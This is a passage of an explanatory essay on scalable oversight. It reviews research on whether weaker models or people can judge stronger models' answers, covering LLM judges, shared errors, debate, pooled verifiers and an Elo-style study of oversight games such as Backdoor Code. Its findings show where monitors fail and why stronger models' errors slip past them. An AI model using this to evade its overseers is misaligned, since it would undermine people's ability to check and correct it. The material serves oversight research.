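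Adding more models may not solve the problem. In the Colombian test, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Choosing a supervisor from a different company may not help much either. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture share more errors. They also found that more accurate models share more errors, even after allowing for those factors. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

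Kim and colleagues also tested scoring by comparison, using one model as the judge and its answers as the answer key for the others. The judge gave weaker models too much credit because it marked shared errors as correct, and stronger models too little because it couldn't reward a right answer to a question it had got wrong. A developer could try to correct for this bias with a few ground-truth labels, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, any such correction still needs at least half as many labels as an evaluation without a judge.

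Even when a judge reads an answer instead of just comparing it with its own, its grading still depends on what it knows. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 160 difficult questions on business and finance. How well a judge graded answers to a question was closely tied to whether it could answer that question itself. But a weak judge given good reference answers graded better than a stronger judge given reference answers written by a model. Good reference answers can therefore make up for a judge's weakness, but only if someone is able to write them.

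### Easier does not mean easy

The P versus NP question is also a poor guide to how many tasks are easy to check. NP contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and many important questions may fall outside it. Even if P and NP differ, that shows only that some problems in NP are harder to solve than to check.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of tasks that are easier, about as hard, and harder to check than to do. Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli is easy, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei notes that preparation can make checking much easier, for example by writing an answer key for a mathematics competition or a good set of tests for a program. He expects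 AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Where an answer key or a good set of tests exists, though, a computer can do the scoring, so a weak supervisor's opinion isn't needed.

Splitting a hard evaluation into smaller ones doesn't always help either. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. To evaluate it, a supervisor might have to ask complex economic questions whose answers might depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. A critic can ask all these questions and leave the supervisor no closer to knowing whether the plan would work.

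Leike also lists exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some encrypted data contains one. He also expects answers designed to deceive to be harder to check than honest ones. Code that might contain an attack is a worrying case, because developers normally check a program partly by running it, and here they can't do that safely. Leike thinks rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. If so, the supervisor would do better to label than to score.

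In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike asks whether the principle also fails for tasks people care about, and claims it holds for academic research. His evidence, from the earlier essay, is an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes perhaps 12 hours in total. Yet separate committees agreed on 77% of their decisions to accept or reject.

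The committees' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time by chance. Committees can also agree because they share a blind spot, as models do. Leike claims only that the result shows evaluation is easier than generation when the task is getting a paper into NeurIPS, which is not quite the same as doing good research.

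John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disagrees with Leike's general picture. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) contrasts his view with that of Paul Christiano, who, by Wentworth's account, thinks that checking is generally easy. Wentworth argues that most household goods have flaws that buyers would pay to avoid if they knew about them, but that manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws because buyers don't know what to look for. He expects the same to happen when people delegate research to AI. In the comments, he adds that he couldn't verify even a mathematical proof that a certain fridge was best for him, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to check the proof's assumptions. Another commenter replies that choosing a fridge isn't a problem in the complexity-theory sense, and offers a cleaner exception to the idea that checking is easy, which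 is counting how many settings satisfy a list of logical conditions. Computer scientists generally believe that such a count is hard to verify.

The best reply to these examples is that a supervisor doesn't have to be able to check every answer. It can reject any answer that is too complicated to follow and ask for a simpler one or a proof. This lowers the true positive rate, since some of the rejected answers will be right, but the trade-off may be worthwhile. Rejecting complicated answers doesn't protect against an answer that looks simple and convincing but has a flaw the supervisor doesn't notice.

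### One model in three roles

How much easier checking is for a language model is something researchers can measure. Saunders and colleagues made an early attempt in 2022. They trained each of their models to answer questions, to judge answers and to write critiques, so that all three skills would draw on the same knowledge. To put the three on a common scale, they measured how good an answer each one led to:

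- *Generator*: take one answer from the model.
- *Discriminator*: take two answers, and keep the one that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- *Critic*: take two answers, have the model criticise each, and keep the one with the less serious valid criticism. Ground truth decides which criticisms are valid.

In *best-of-2* selection, a generator makes two attempts and a discriminator, such as a judge or critic, picks one. Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent. Both attempts are then right in 36% of cases, both are wrong in 16%, and exactly one is right in 48%. The discriminator's choice affects accuracy only in that 48%. If it picks the right answer in three quarters of those cases, accuracy rises from 60% to 72%. A perfect discriminator would raise it to 84%.

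A discriminator can get many verdicts right just by recognising which questions are hard and rejecting most answers to them. Best-of-2 selection avoids this problem because it always compares two answers to the same question.

Both the discriminator and the critic improved on the generator, except on tasks that a model couldn't do at all. Which of the two did better depended on the task:

| Task | What a critique has to contain | Better at choosing |
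|---|---|---|
| Summarizing a text on a given topic | A flaw in the summary | Discriminator |
| 3-SAT | A condition that the answer does not satisfy | Discriminator |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critic |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Critic |

The critic's lead on the last two tasks may not be real, because its score is calculated with help from ground truth. Suppose a critic is given one right and one wrong answer, guesses blindly, and happens to name the real error a quarter of the time. The scoring uses ground truth to discard every false criticism, including anything the critic writes about the right answer. When the critic names the real error, only the criticism of the wrong answer is left, so the right answer wins. In the other three quarters of cases, no criticism is left, and choosing at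 random picks the right answer half the time. The guessing critic therefore scores 62.5%, while a guessing discriminator would score 50%.

Saunders and colleagues suspected that this explained why the critic came out ahead on the simple tasks, but they didn't test it. They considered the help a real advantage wherever a human can easily tell whether a critique is valid. Summarization had no objective answer key, so human ratings served as ground truth, and the raters sometimes missed flaws.

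The discriminator's lead on summarization suggests that the model could detect some flaws that it couldn't put into words. This would matter for safety, since people can't act on a problem that the model doesn't describe to them. Leike called the lead surprisingly small but found it worrying that it didn't shrink as the models grew. Part of the lead may have come from recognising a careless writer's style rather than from detecting flaws. In another test, the model was given an honest summary and a deliberately misleading one. It picked the honest one more often when it judged the summaries directly than when it wrote critiques and rated how helpful they were, even when it could choose the best of many critiques.

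The models in these experiments date from 2022, and each judged and criticised its own answers. The results therefore show that scoring and critiquing can draw out knowledge a model doesn't use when it answers, but not whether a weak model can do the same for a stronger one.

### Models that write better than they choose

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that seems to contradict the idea that checking is easier. The study compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, including summaries, dialogues and common-sense questions. In one version of each task, the models and people had to write an answer, and in the other they had to choose the correct answer from a list. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing. Both models did so on 7.

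The choice became much harder for the models when the wrong options were subtle. On one summarization dataset, GPT-4 always picked the correct summary when the alternatives were far off topic, but its accuracy fell to 19% when they were only slightly wrong. People remained accurate. The models also made mistakes when asked about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one.

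The paradox West and colleagues describe doesn't contradict the claim that checking is easier than solving, because they compare models with people. They ask whether a model that writes as well as a person also chooses as well as that person. A model can fail this test and still be better at choosing than at writing. With images, for example, the systems that matched pictures to descriptions were more accurate than the system that generated the pictures. The result still counts as support for the paradox because the matching systems were less accurate than people.

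The writing and judging versions of a task can also differ in difficulty. Many summaries of an article are acceptable, so a writer can stick to what is easy to get right. A judge has to deal with whatever mistakes turn up, including some that the researchers in this experiment had made hard to spot. Paid raters decided whether the written answers were acceptable, and in a separate comparison they often preferred GPT-4's answers for their length and elegance.

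The drop from 100% to 19% is still a reason for caution about using models as judges, even though GPT-4 is now an old model. A strong model's mistakes are more likely to resemble the subtle options than the obvious ones. West and colleagues also expected the paradox to be more pronounced in smaller models, which serve as the weak supervisor in most experiments.

### Facts that a model has half learned

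Davidson and colleagues saw the gap between checking and answering open and close during training. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. At each stage of training, the researchers asked them to supply the missing name, confirm the correct one and reject a false one.

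The models consistently learned to check a fact before they could produce it. For a while, some could tell true statements from false ones well above chance but hardly ever supplied the right name. The gap usually closed with more training. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' recall collapsed, while their ability to check declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

Checking is therefore most useful for facts that a supervisor has half learned. A supervisor that has seen too little of a fact can neither state nor recognise it, while one that can reliably recall it can write the label itself. Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models did best on recent and widely reported facts. They never became fully reliable at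 both recalling and checking lottery numbers, which few people write about.

When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If two people propose different scores and one is right, the model will accept only the right one about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither.

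GPT 5.4 recognised some scores that it couldn't recall. If it had only recalled its own answer and looked for a match, it would have accepted just 50% of the right scores and rejected nearly all of the wrong ones, missing only those that matched its own errors. Its balanced accuracy would then have been about 75%, but it was 84%. The benefit is smaller than the jump from 50% to 84% suggests, because guessing already scores 50% on a yes-or-no question.

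Checking an answer can also be harder than finding one. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models with a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer when asked the question, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to check them. If a fact has changed, such a model would write the correct label but, as a judge, would also accept the outdated answer. Commercial models made a similar mistake about the weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held a given chart position in a nearby week than a random song from the top ten.

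Greater reasoning effort didn't close the gap. It made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements, and their overall ability to check hardly changed. Model size made more difference. The smaller models in each family kept more of their ability to accept true statements than of their ability to reject false ones, which is a serious weakness in a judge whose main job is to catch errors. The smallest, GPT 5.4 Nano, usually declined to answer when asked to recall the more obscure facts, but it declined less often when asked to check a proposed answer.

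## What makes a stronger model's errors hard to catch

Judges accept most of a stronger model's right answers, but they miss more of its mistakes than they would in a weaker model's work. The smaller models in Davidson and colleagues' tests had a similar weakness. If the effect is large, scoring may fail on the answers it was meant to help with.

### Fifteen models judging one another

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models answer the same 4,444 problems and then judge the answers. The problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. All 15 models were released between May 2024 and April 2025.

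Each model answered each problem 64 times. Its share of right answers measured its ability, and the average across all models measured how easy the problem was. The judges read eight of each model's answers to a problem, four right and four wrong where possible, and reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

Judges accepted more of the right answers on easier problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they rejected. Zhou and colleagues trace this to the judges' tendency to solve the problem themselves and compare results. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five differently coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up identical. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which match, and returning either of those two makes the bags identical, so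 the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, got this right. GPT-4o, acting as judge, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer.

When GPT-4o rejected right answers to hard problems, its reasoning contained a solving mistake of this kind 39.1% of the time. Such mistakes are a common cause of wrong rejections, but they don't explain most of them.

A supervisor can at least tell when to distrust its own rejections. The researchers also estimated difficulty without ground truth, by sampling eight answers from a small model and measuring how much they disagreed. The true positive rate varied with this estimate in the same way.

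The strength of the model that wrote the answer mainly affected the true negative rate, which is the share of wrong answers the verifier rejected. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't due to strong models failing only on harder problems. True positive rates, the share of correct answers accepted, were mostly above 70% and rose slightly with the strength of the answering model.

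Another example shows how a judge can miss an error on a problem it can solve. Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. The sum is even if both primes are odd (25 cases out of 36) or if both are 2 (one case), so the answer is 26/36 = 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but counted those cases as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B found the contradiction and calculated 13/18 itself.

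GPT-4o's answer to the same problem began with the false claim that both numbers must be odd, then calculated 25/36 without another error. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the answer and repeated the false claim in its own explanation. If it had labelled the problem without seeing GPT-4o's argument, it would probably have got the answer right.

To see whether this was typical, Zhou and colleagues had another model check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing conclusions. Stronger models made fewer of these errors. Judges that rely on such errors to spot wrong answers therefore have fewer to find as the answerer improves, even if it still gets some problems wrong.

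Even when the judge was told to solve the problem first, the true negative rate still fell as the answerers got stronger. The same happened with a much larger judge, Qwen3-235B, and with versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering. Longer reasoning did help the Qwen3 judges catch more errors on easy problems.

### When the judge's own ability matters

Averaged over all problems, judges that are better at solving problems are also better at checking answers, and the relationship is close to a straight line. It looks different when the problems are split by difficulty:

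| Share of all models' answers that were right | How balanced accuracy changes as the judge gets better at solving |
|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | Levels off at about 65% in mathematics, hardly changes in the other subjects |
| 40–50% (medium) | Rises steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 80–90% (easy) | Rises steadily until the judge solves about 90% of the problems, then much faster |

On hard problems, even the best judges often can't find the answer. On mathematics problems where 20–30% of all answers were right, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% when judging answers. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points. Being able to solve a problem is therefore not enough to catch a subtle mistake in another model's solution.

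On hard verbal reasoning questions, the judges did worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options, and the judge always picks a wrong one and rejects any answer that differs from its own. It never accepts the right answer, so its true positive rate is zero. When the answerer is also wrong, the two agree half the time, so the judge rejects only half of the wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With ten options, two wrong answers would match only one time in nine, and balanced accuracy would be 44%.

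### Why a better judge may add little

Suppose a developer keeps only the answers that a judge accepts. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by

true positive rate / (1 − true negative rate)

Qwen2.5-72B's true negative rate is 68% for the weaker answerer and 17% for the stronger one. If it accepts 90% of right answers in both cases, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.90 / 0.32, or about 2.8, for the weaker answerer, but only by 0.90 / 0.83, or about 1.08, for the stronger one. If half of the weaker model's answers are right, 74% of the accepted ones will be. If 80% of the stronger model's answers are right, 81% of the accepted ones will be, compared with 92% if the judge still caught 68% of the errors.

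GPT-4o's verdicts helped weaker answerers most. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, they narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. With strong answerers, the gain in mathematics was never more than about 10 points, and Qwen2.5-7B was nearly as good a judge as GPT-4o.

The two judges also performed similarly on very easy and very hard problems. A weak judge can therefore sometimes replace a strong one, but mainly on problems where neither helps much. Most answers to easy problems are already right, and neither judge can reliably check the hardest ones. On verbal reasoning questions answered by the strongest model, both judges caught fewer than half of the errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o.

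### Olympiad proofs, one step at a time

Zhou and colleagues used only problems with known final answers, which proofs often lack. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on proofs, using 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems. The solutions came from Gemini 2.5 Pro (released in March 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025), which were among the leading models of the time. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient support or depended on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 1,080 steps (58%) were right.

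Then 29 judges marked the same steps. The table shows eight of them, with the overall share of correct verdicts worked out from the two rates:

| Judge | Released | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 94% | 79% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 88% | 79% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-20B | August 2025 | 93% | 57% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 98% | 44% | 75% |
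| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 93% | 38% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 98% | 14% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 98% | 10% | 61% |
| *Accepts everything* | | 100% | 0% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 84% | 13% | 55% |

The weakest judges marked nearly every step correct. Qwen2.5-7B rejected correct steps slightly more often than incorrect ones, so it did worse than a judge that accepts everything. Even Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly good open judge, accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, a gap that the human experts noticed.

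Some judges had scored much higher on easier tests. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained specifically to score steps, got 78.3 out of 100 for finding the first error on an earlier benchmark, but 37.3 on this one.

Pandit and colleagues also found that, on all but a few problems, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 got a larger share of steps right when checking their own solutions than when writing them. The researchers conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, and that judges may not need to be as powerful as the models they check.

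The two results are compatible because a model can check more steps correctly than it writes while missing nine errors in ten. A judge that accepts every step is right as often as the answerer, and a judge does better if it catches more wrong steps than it rejects right ones. Llama 3.3 70B caught only 79 of the 780 wrong steps but rejected only 17 of the 1,080 right ones, so it judged 61% of steps correctly, compared with 58% for accepting everything. The self-checking result also comes from three leading models, not from weak supervisors.

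The results for gpt-oss-20B are better evidence for the researchers' optimism. It has less than a third as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B but caught more than five times as many errors, and it also beat Claude Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning raised its score on a combined measure of the two rates from 60 at its lowest reasoning setting to 71 at its highest. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts hardly changed the score. A weak supervisor may therefore gain more from checking an answer at length than from checking it quickly many times.

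Here too, how easily errors were caught depended on which model made them. Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes were the easiest for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 itself to catch. It was also the weakest of the three at solving the problems, with only 4 of its 72 solutions right throughout. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each caught the smallest share of errors when checking Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions.

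Rejecting a flawed proof was also easier than saying where it first went wrong. GPT-5 marked at least one step as wrong in 94% of the flawed solutions, but when asked for the first wrong step, it answered correctly in only 63%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 16% and 1%. A model that can score a solution may therefore be unable to critique it precisely, though it might still be able to suggest in general terms what to recheck.

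### Questions the judge cannot answer

Scoring can go beyond labelling only if judges do well on some questions they can't answer themselves. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having the same models answer questions and judge answers to them. As judges, the models saw 350 pairs of answers written by GPT-4o, each with one right answer and one wrong. They saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the right answer both times, so a judge guessing at random each time would succeed on only 25% of the pairs.

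The table gives each model's accuracy as a solver, then as a judge. All four models date from 2024.

| Model | All questions | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% → 57% | 59% → 75% | 74% → 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% → 64% | 61% → 66% | 88% → 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58% → 57% | 63% → 70% | 67% → 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% → 47% | 38% → 64% | 64% → 26% |

Overall, judging was hardly easier than solving, even though the judge chose between only two answers. For all four models, judging was easier than solving in mathematics, as the argument for scoring predicts, but harder in coding. A program can be wrong because its author overlooked one case, and a judge that only reads the code may miss it too.

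These averages don't show whether a model judges poorly on the same questions it fails to answer. In the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, judges tended to do so. They collected 1,200 answers from six models released in 2024 and measured the judges' agreement with human experts by *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In one set of comparisons, judges without a reference answer scored 0.56 on questions they could answer themselves and 0.22 on questions they couldn't.

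Some questions may be hard both to answer and to judge, so this difference alone doesn't prove that the judges lacked the necessary knowledge. Stronger evidence comes from giving the judges reference answers. With an expert's reference answer, their agreement on the questions they couldn't answer rose from 0.22 to 0.57. With a deliberately wrong one, their agreement over all questions fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The judges could compare answers well enough, but without a reference they often had nothing reliable to compare them with.

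A judge can't fix this by writing its own reference answer. When GPT-4o wrote one before choosing between pairs of answers, its kappa was only 0.16 on the questions it couldn't answer. Another model's answers may not be reliable either. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in a popular benchmark, and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

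This weakens the claim that scoring escapes the limits of labelling. A supervisor that needs a correct answer to judge one could have supplied that answer as a label. Exceptions such as JudgeBench's mathematics problems and the basketball scores that GPT 5.4 could recognise but not recall are still useful, but a supervisor would need to know which kind of question it faced before relying on its verdict.

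### Newer judges, older answers

Judges have improved a great deal since 2024. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, reached 81% on JudgeBench at its highest setting. On the benchmark's 154 general knowledge pairs, GPT-4o scored 51% and o3-mini 68%. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists 93.5% for Kimi-K3, 90.9% for Qwen 3.6-27B and 88.3% for Gemma-4-31B, apparently on the same pairs.

But GPT-4o wrote all the answers in those pairs, so the newer judges are assessing a much older model. JudgeBench first tested whether models could judge answers from one of the strongest models available, but for current models it is closer to a test of how well strong judges assess a weak model's answers. The high scores therefore don't show that Gemma-4-31B could catch errors made by a leading model of 2026.

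In 2024, judges' accuracy already depended on which model wrote the answers. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64% to 45%. GPT-4o was also slightly less accurate on Claude's answers (54%) than on its own (57%), so a model's own mistakes aren't always the hardest for it to judge. Claude's answers seem to have been harder for both judges.

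Specialised training may let a small model judge a larger one. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored 62% on JudgeBench, compared with 41% for the Llama model of the same size that it came from and 57% for GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can train a weak model to judge a stronger one. But some of the advantage may come from the format. A reward model rates each answer separately, so it can't lose marks for giving a different verdict when the order changes, and random guessing would score 50% instead of 25%.

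### Pooling judges that share blind spots

Combining several weak judges might make up for their individual failures, but less so if they miss the same errors. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a test in which 14 models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback.

Suppose five judges each accept 96% of right answers and reject 25% of wrong ones. The pool could reject an answer when most of the judges object or when any one of them does. The results depend on how much their errors overlap:

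| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 96% | 25% |
| Majority vote, independent errors | Over 99% | 10% |
| Any objection counts, independent errors | 82% | 76% |
| Either rule, identical errors | 96% | 25% |

Taking a majority vote among five judges of this kind makes them worse at catching errors, because at least three have to notice the same error. Letting any one judge veto an answer works much better, though it also rejects some right answers. Neither rule helps if all five judges miss the same errors.

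Real judges fall between these two extremes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. Models may also accept the same arguments, as when Qwen2.5-72B repeated GPT-4o's mistake about the primes.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, present a more sophisticated way to pool judges, called Weaver. It gives more weight to reliable judges, and it estimates their reliability mostly from how often they agree. For two judges whose errors are independent, the share of answers that both accept should be

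p × a₁ × a₂ + (1 − p) × b₁ × b₂

where p is the share of answers that are right, a is a judge's true positive rate, and b is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Weaver can observe how often each pair of judges agrees and can estimate p from a few ground-truth labels, for about 1% of the questions. With enough judges, it can then find the values of a and b that best fit all the observed agreements.

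For example, suppose half the answers are right and each of two judges accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Each judge accepts 60% of the answers overall. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept the same answer 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Because both respond to whether the answer is right, both accept it 45% of the time. Weaver treats this extra agreement as a sign of accuracy. But two judges that both favour confident prose would also agree more often than chance, so Weaver could overestimate their accuracy.

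Weaver's results are still impressive. Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024, wrote 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks, and 33 judges and reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters scored them:

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Simple average of ten highly ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
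| Perfect judge | 91.9% |

Adding more judges helped less and less. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute this to biases that the judges share on hard questions, where the method's assumption that judges err independently is also least safe. The task also left more room for error than checking a single answer, because Weaver only had to rank one right answer above the wrong ones and could misjudge many of the other 99.

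The largest judges in the experiment were as big as the answerer, so it doesn't show that a pool of weak judges can supervise a much stronger model. In a smaller version, the answerer and the largest judges each had 8 billion parameters, and Weaver reached 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a 0.4-billion-parameter model to predict Weaver's verdicts on Llama 3.3 70B's answers, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. So a judge can be far smaller than the answerer once trained, though this one was trained on verdicts from judges as large as the answerer.

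### Oversight as a contest

The answers in these experiments contain ordinary mistakes, because nobody trained the answerers to get errors past these judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a harsher situation, in which an overseer and a stronger system play against each other. It rates both sides on the Elo scale used in chess. In each game, a model's rating rises with its general ability, between a floor where it can't do the task at all and a ceiling where more ability no longer helps.

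The paper estimates how often oversight succeeds when the strong system's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a game of hidden identities) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about 9% on average. With the same gap, the overseer does hardly better in the oversight games Backdoor Code and Wargames, so its role does almost nothing to offset the gap in ability. In debate, the overseer succeeds about half the time. These success rates fall further when the system being overseen is stronger.

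These figures already allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in some game. A single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. If the overseer has no advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps both succeed only 6% of the time. Adding intermediate models therefore helps only on tasks where checking gives the overseer a substantial advantage.

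## One weak judge tested as answerer, as scorer and with a critic's help

Having one weak model answer a set of questions and also judge a stronger model's answers to them can show whether scoring is easier than answering. The closest experiments to this are on debate, in which copies of a strong model argue in front of a weak judge. To find out whether the arguments help, researchers also test the judge alone, and often after it has heard from a single strong adviser, a setup called *consultancy*.

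### Choosing between two answers

The most encouraging early results came from reading comprehension experiments in which the strong models could read a story and the judge could not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI judges picked the correct one of two answers 48% of the time on their own, 54% after questioning one adviser and 76% after a debate. Non-expert human judges scored 60%, 78% and 88% under the same conditions. But the judges lacked information as well as skill, and the debaters could supply some of that information by quoting the story.

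Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps when the judge can see everything the debaters see. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave every question two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

| Questions | Debate compared with one adviser | Debate compared with answering alone |
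|---|---|---|
| About a text the judge can't see | Better | Better, except for Gemma 7B |
| On mathematics, logic, science and other subjects, with nothing hidden | Better | Better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| With images, nothing hidden (Gemini 1.5 Pro only) | Better | No clear difference |

The judge did better when it could read the hidden text itself than after any debate. When no text was hidden, the benefit of debate was small at best. Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself.

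Debate consistently beat consultancy, but its lead is less impressive because the adviser in consultancy had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on their type, and the judges were about equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. Training on these judges' scores would therefore reinforce whatever the adviser already tended to answer. When an opponent argued against the adviser, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected a few more of the right ones.

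Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, and traced 11 of the mistakes to errors in the judge's own reasoning. The debater arguing for the correct answer had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge didn't use that point.

People may benefit more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the judges were deliberately given a false belief about the subject beforehand. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after the debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though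 the fall could be due to chance. Most of the other AI judges showed no comparable gain. The human result is encouraging for debate because weak models are stand-ins for human supervisors, but 58% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

These experiments show how much arguments help a judge, but they allow only two possible answers, which makes labelling and scoring the same task. Separating the two requires a test in which the judge produces an answer from scratch in one role and assesses a finished answer in the other.

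### Five judges and their stronger partners

Elasky and colleagues do this with tasks that have too many possible answers to guess. For programming, they used 976 competition problems, where a program is right if it passes a set of hidden tests. For logic, they used the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

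They paired five weak judges with five strong models and tested each judge in four ways:

- *Solving*: the judge sees only the task and produces its own answer, which makes it a labeller.
- *Bare answer*: the judge sees the strong model's answer and says whether it is right.
- *Advocacy*: the judge also reads the strong model's speeches in defence of its answer.
- *Critic*: a second copy of the strong model examines the answer, decides whether to agree with it, and argues for its decision while the first copy defends its answer.

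The critic can agree, and often does, so it provides a second opinion with reasons. No model has to argue for a side it wouldn't choose.

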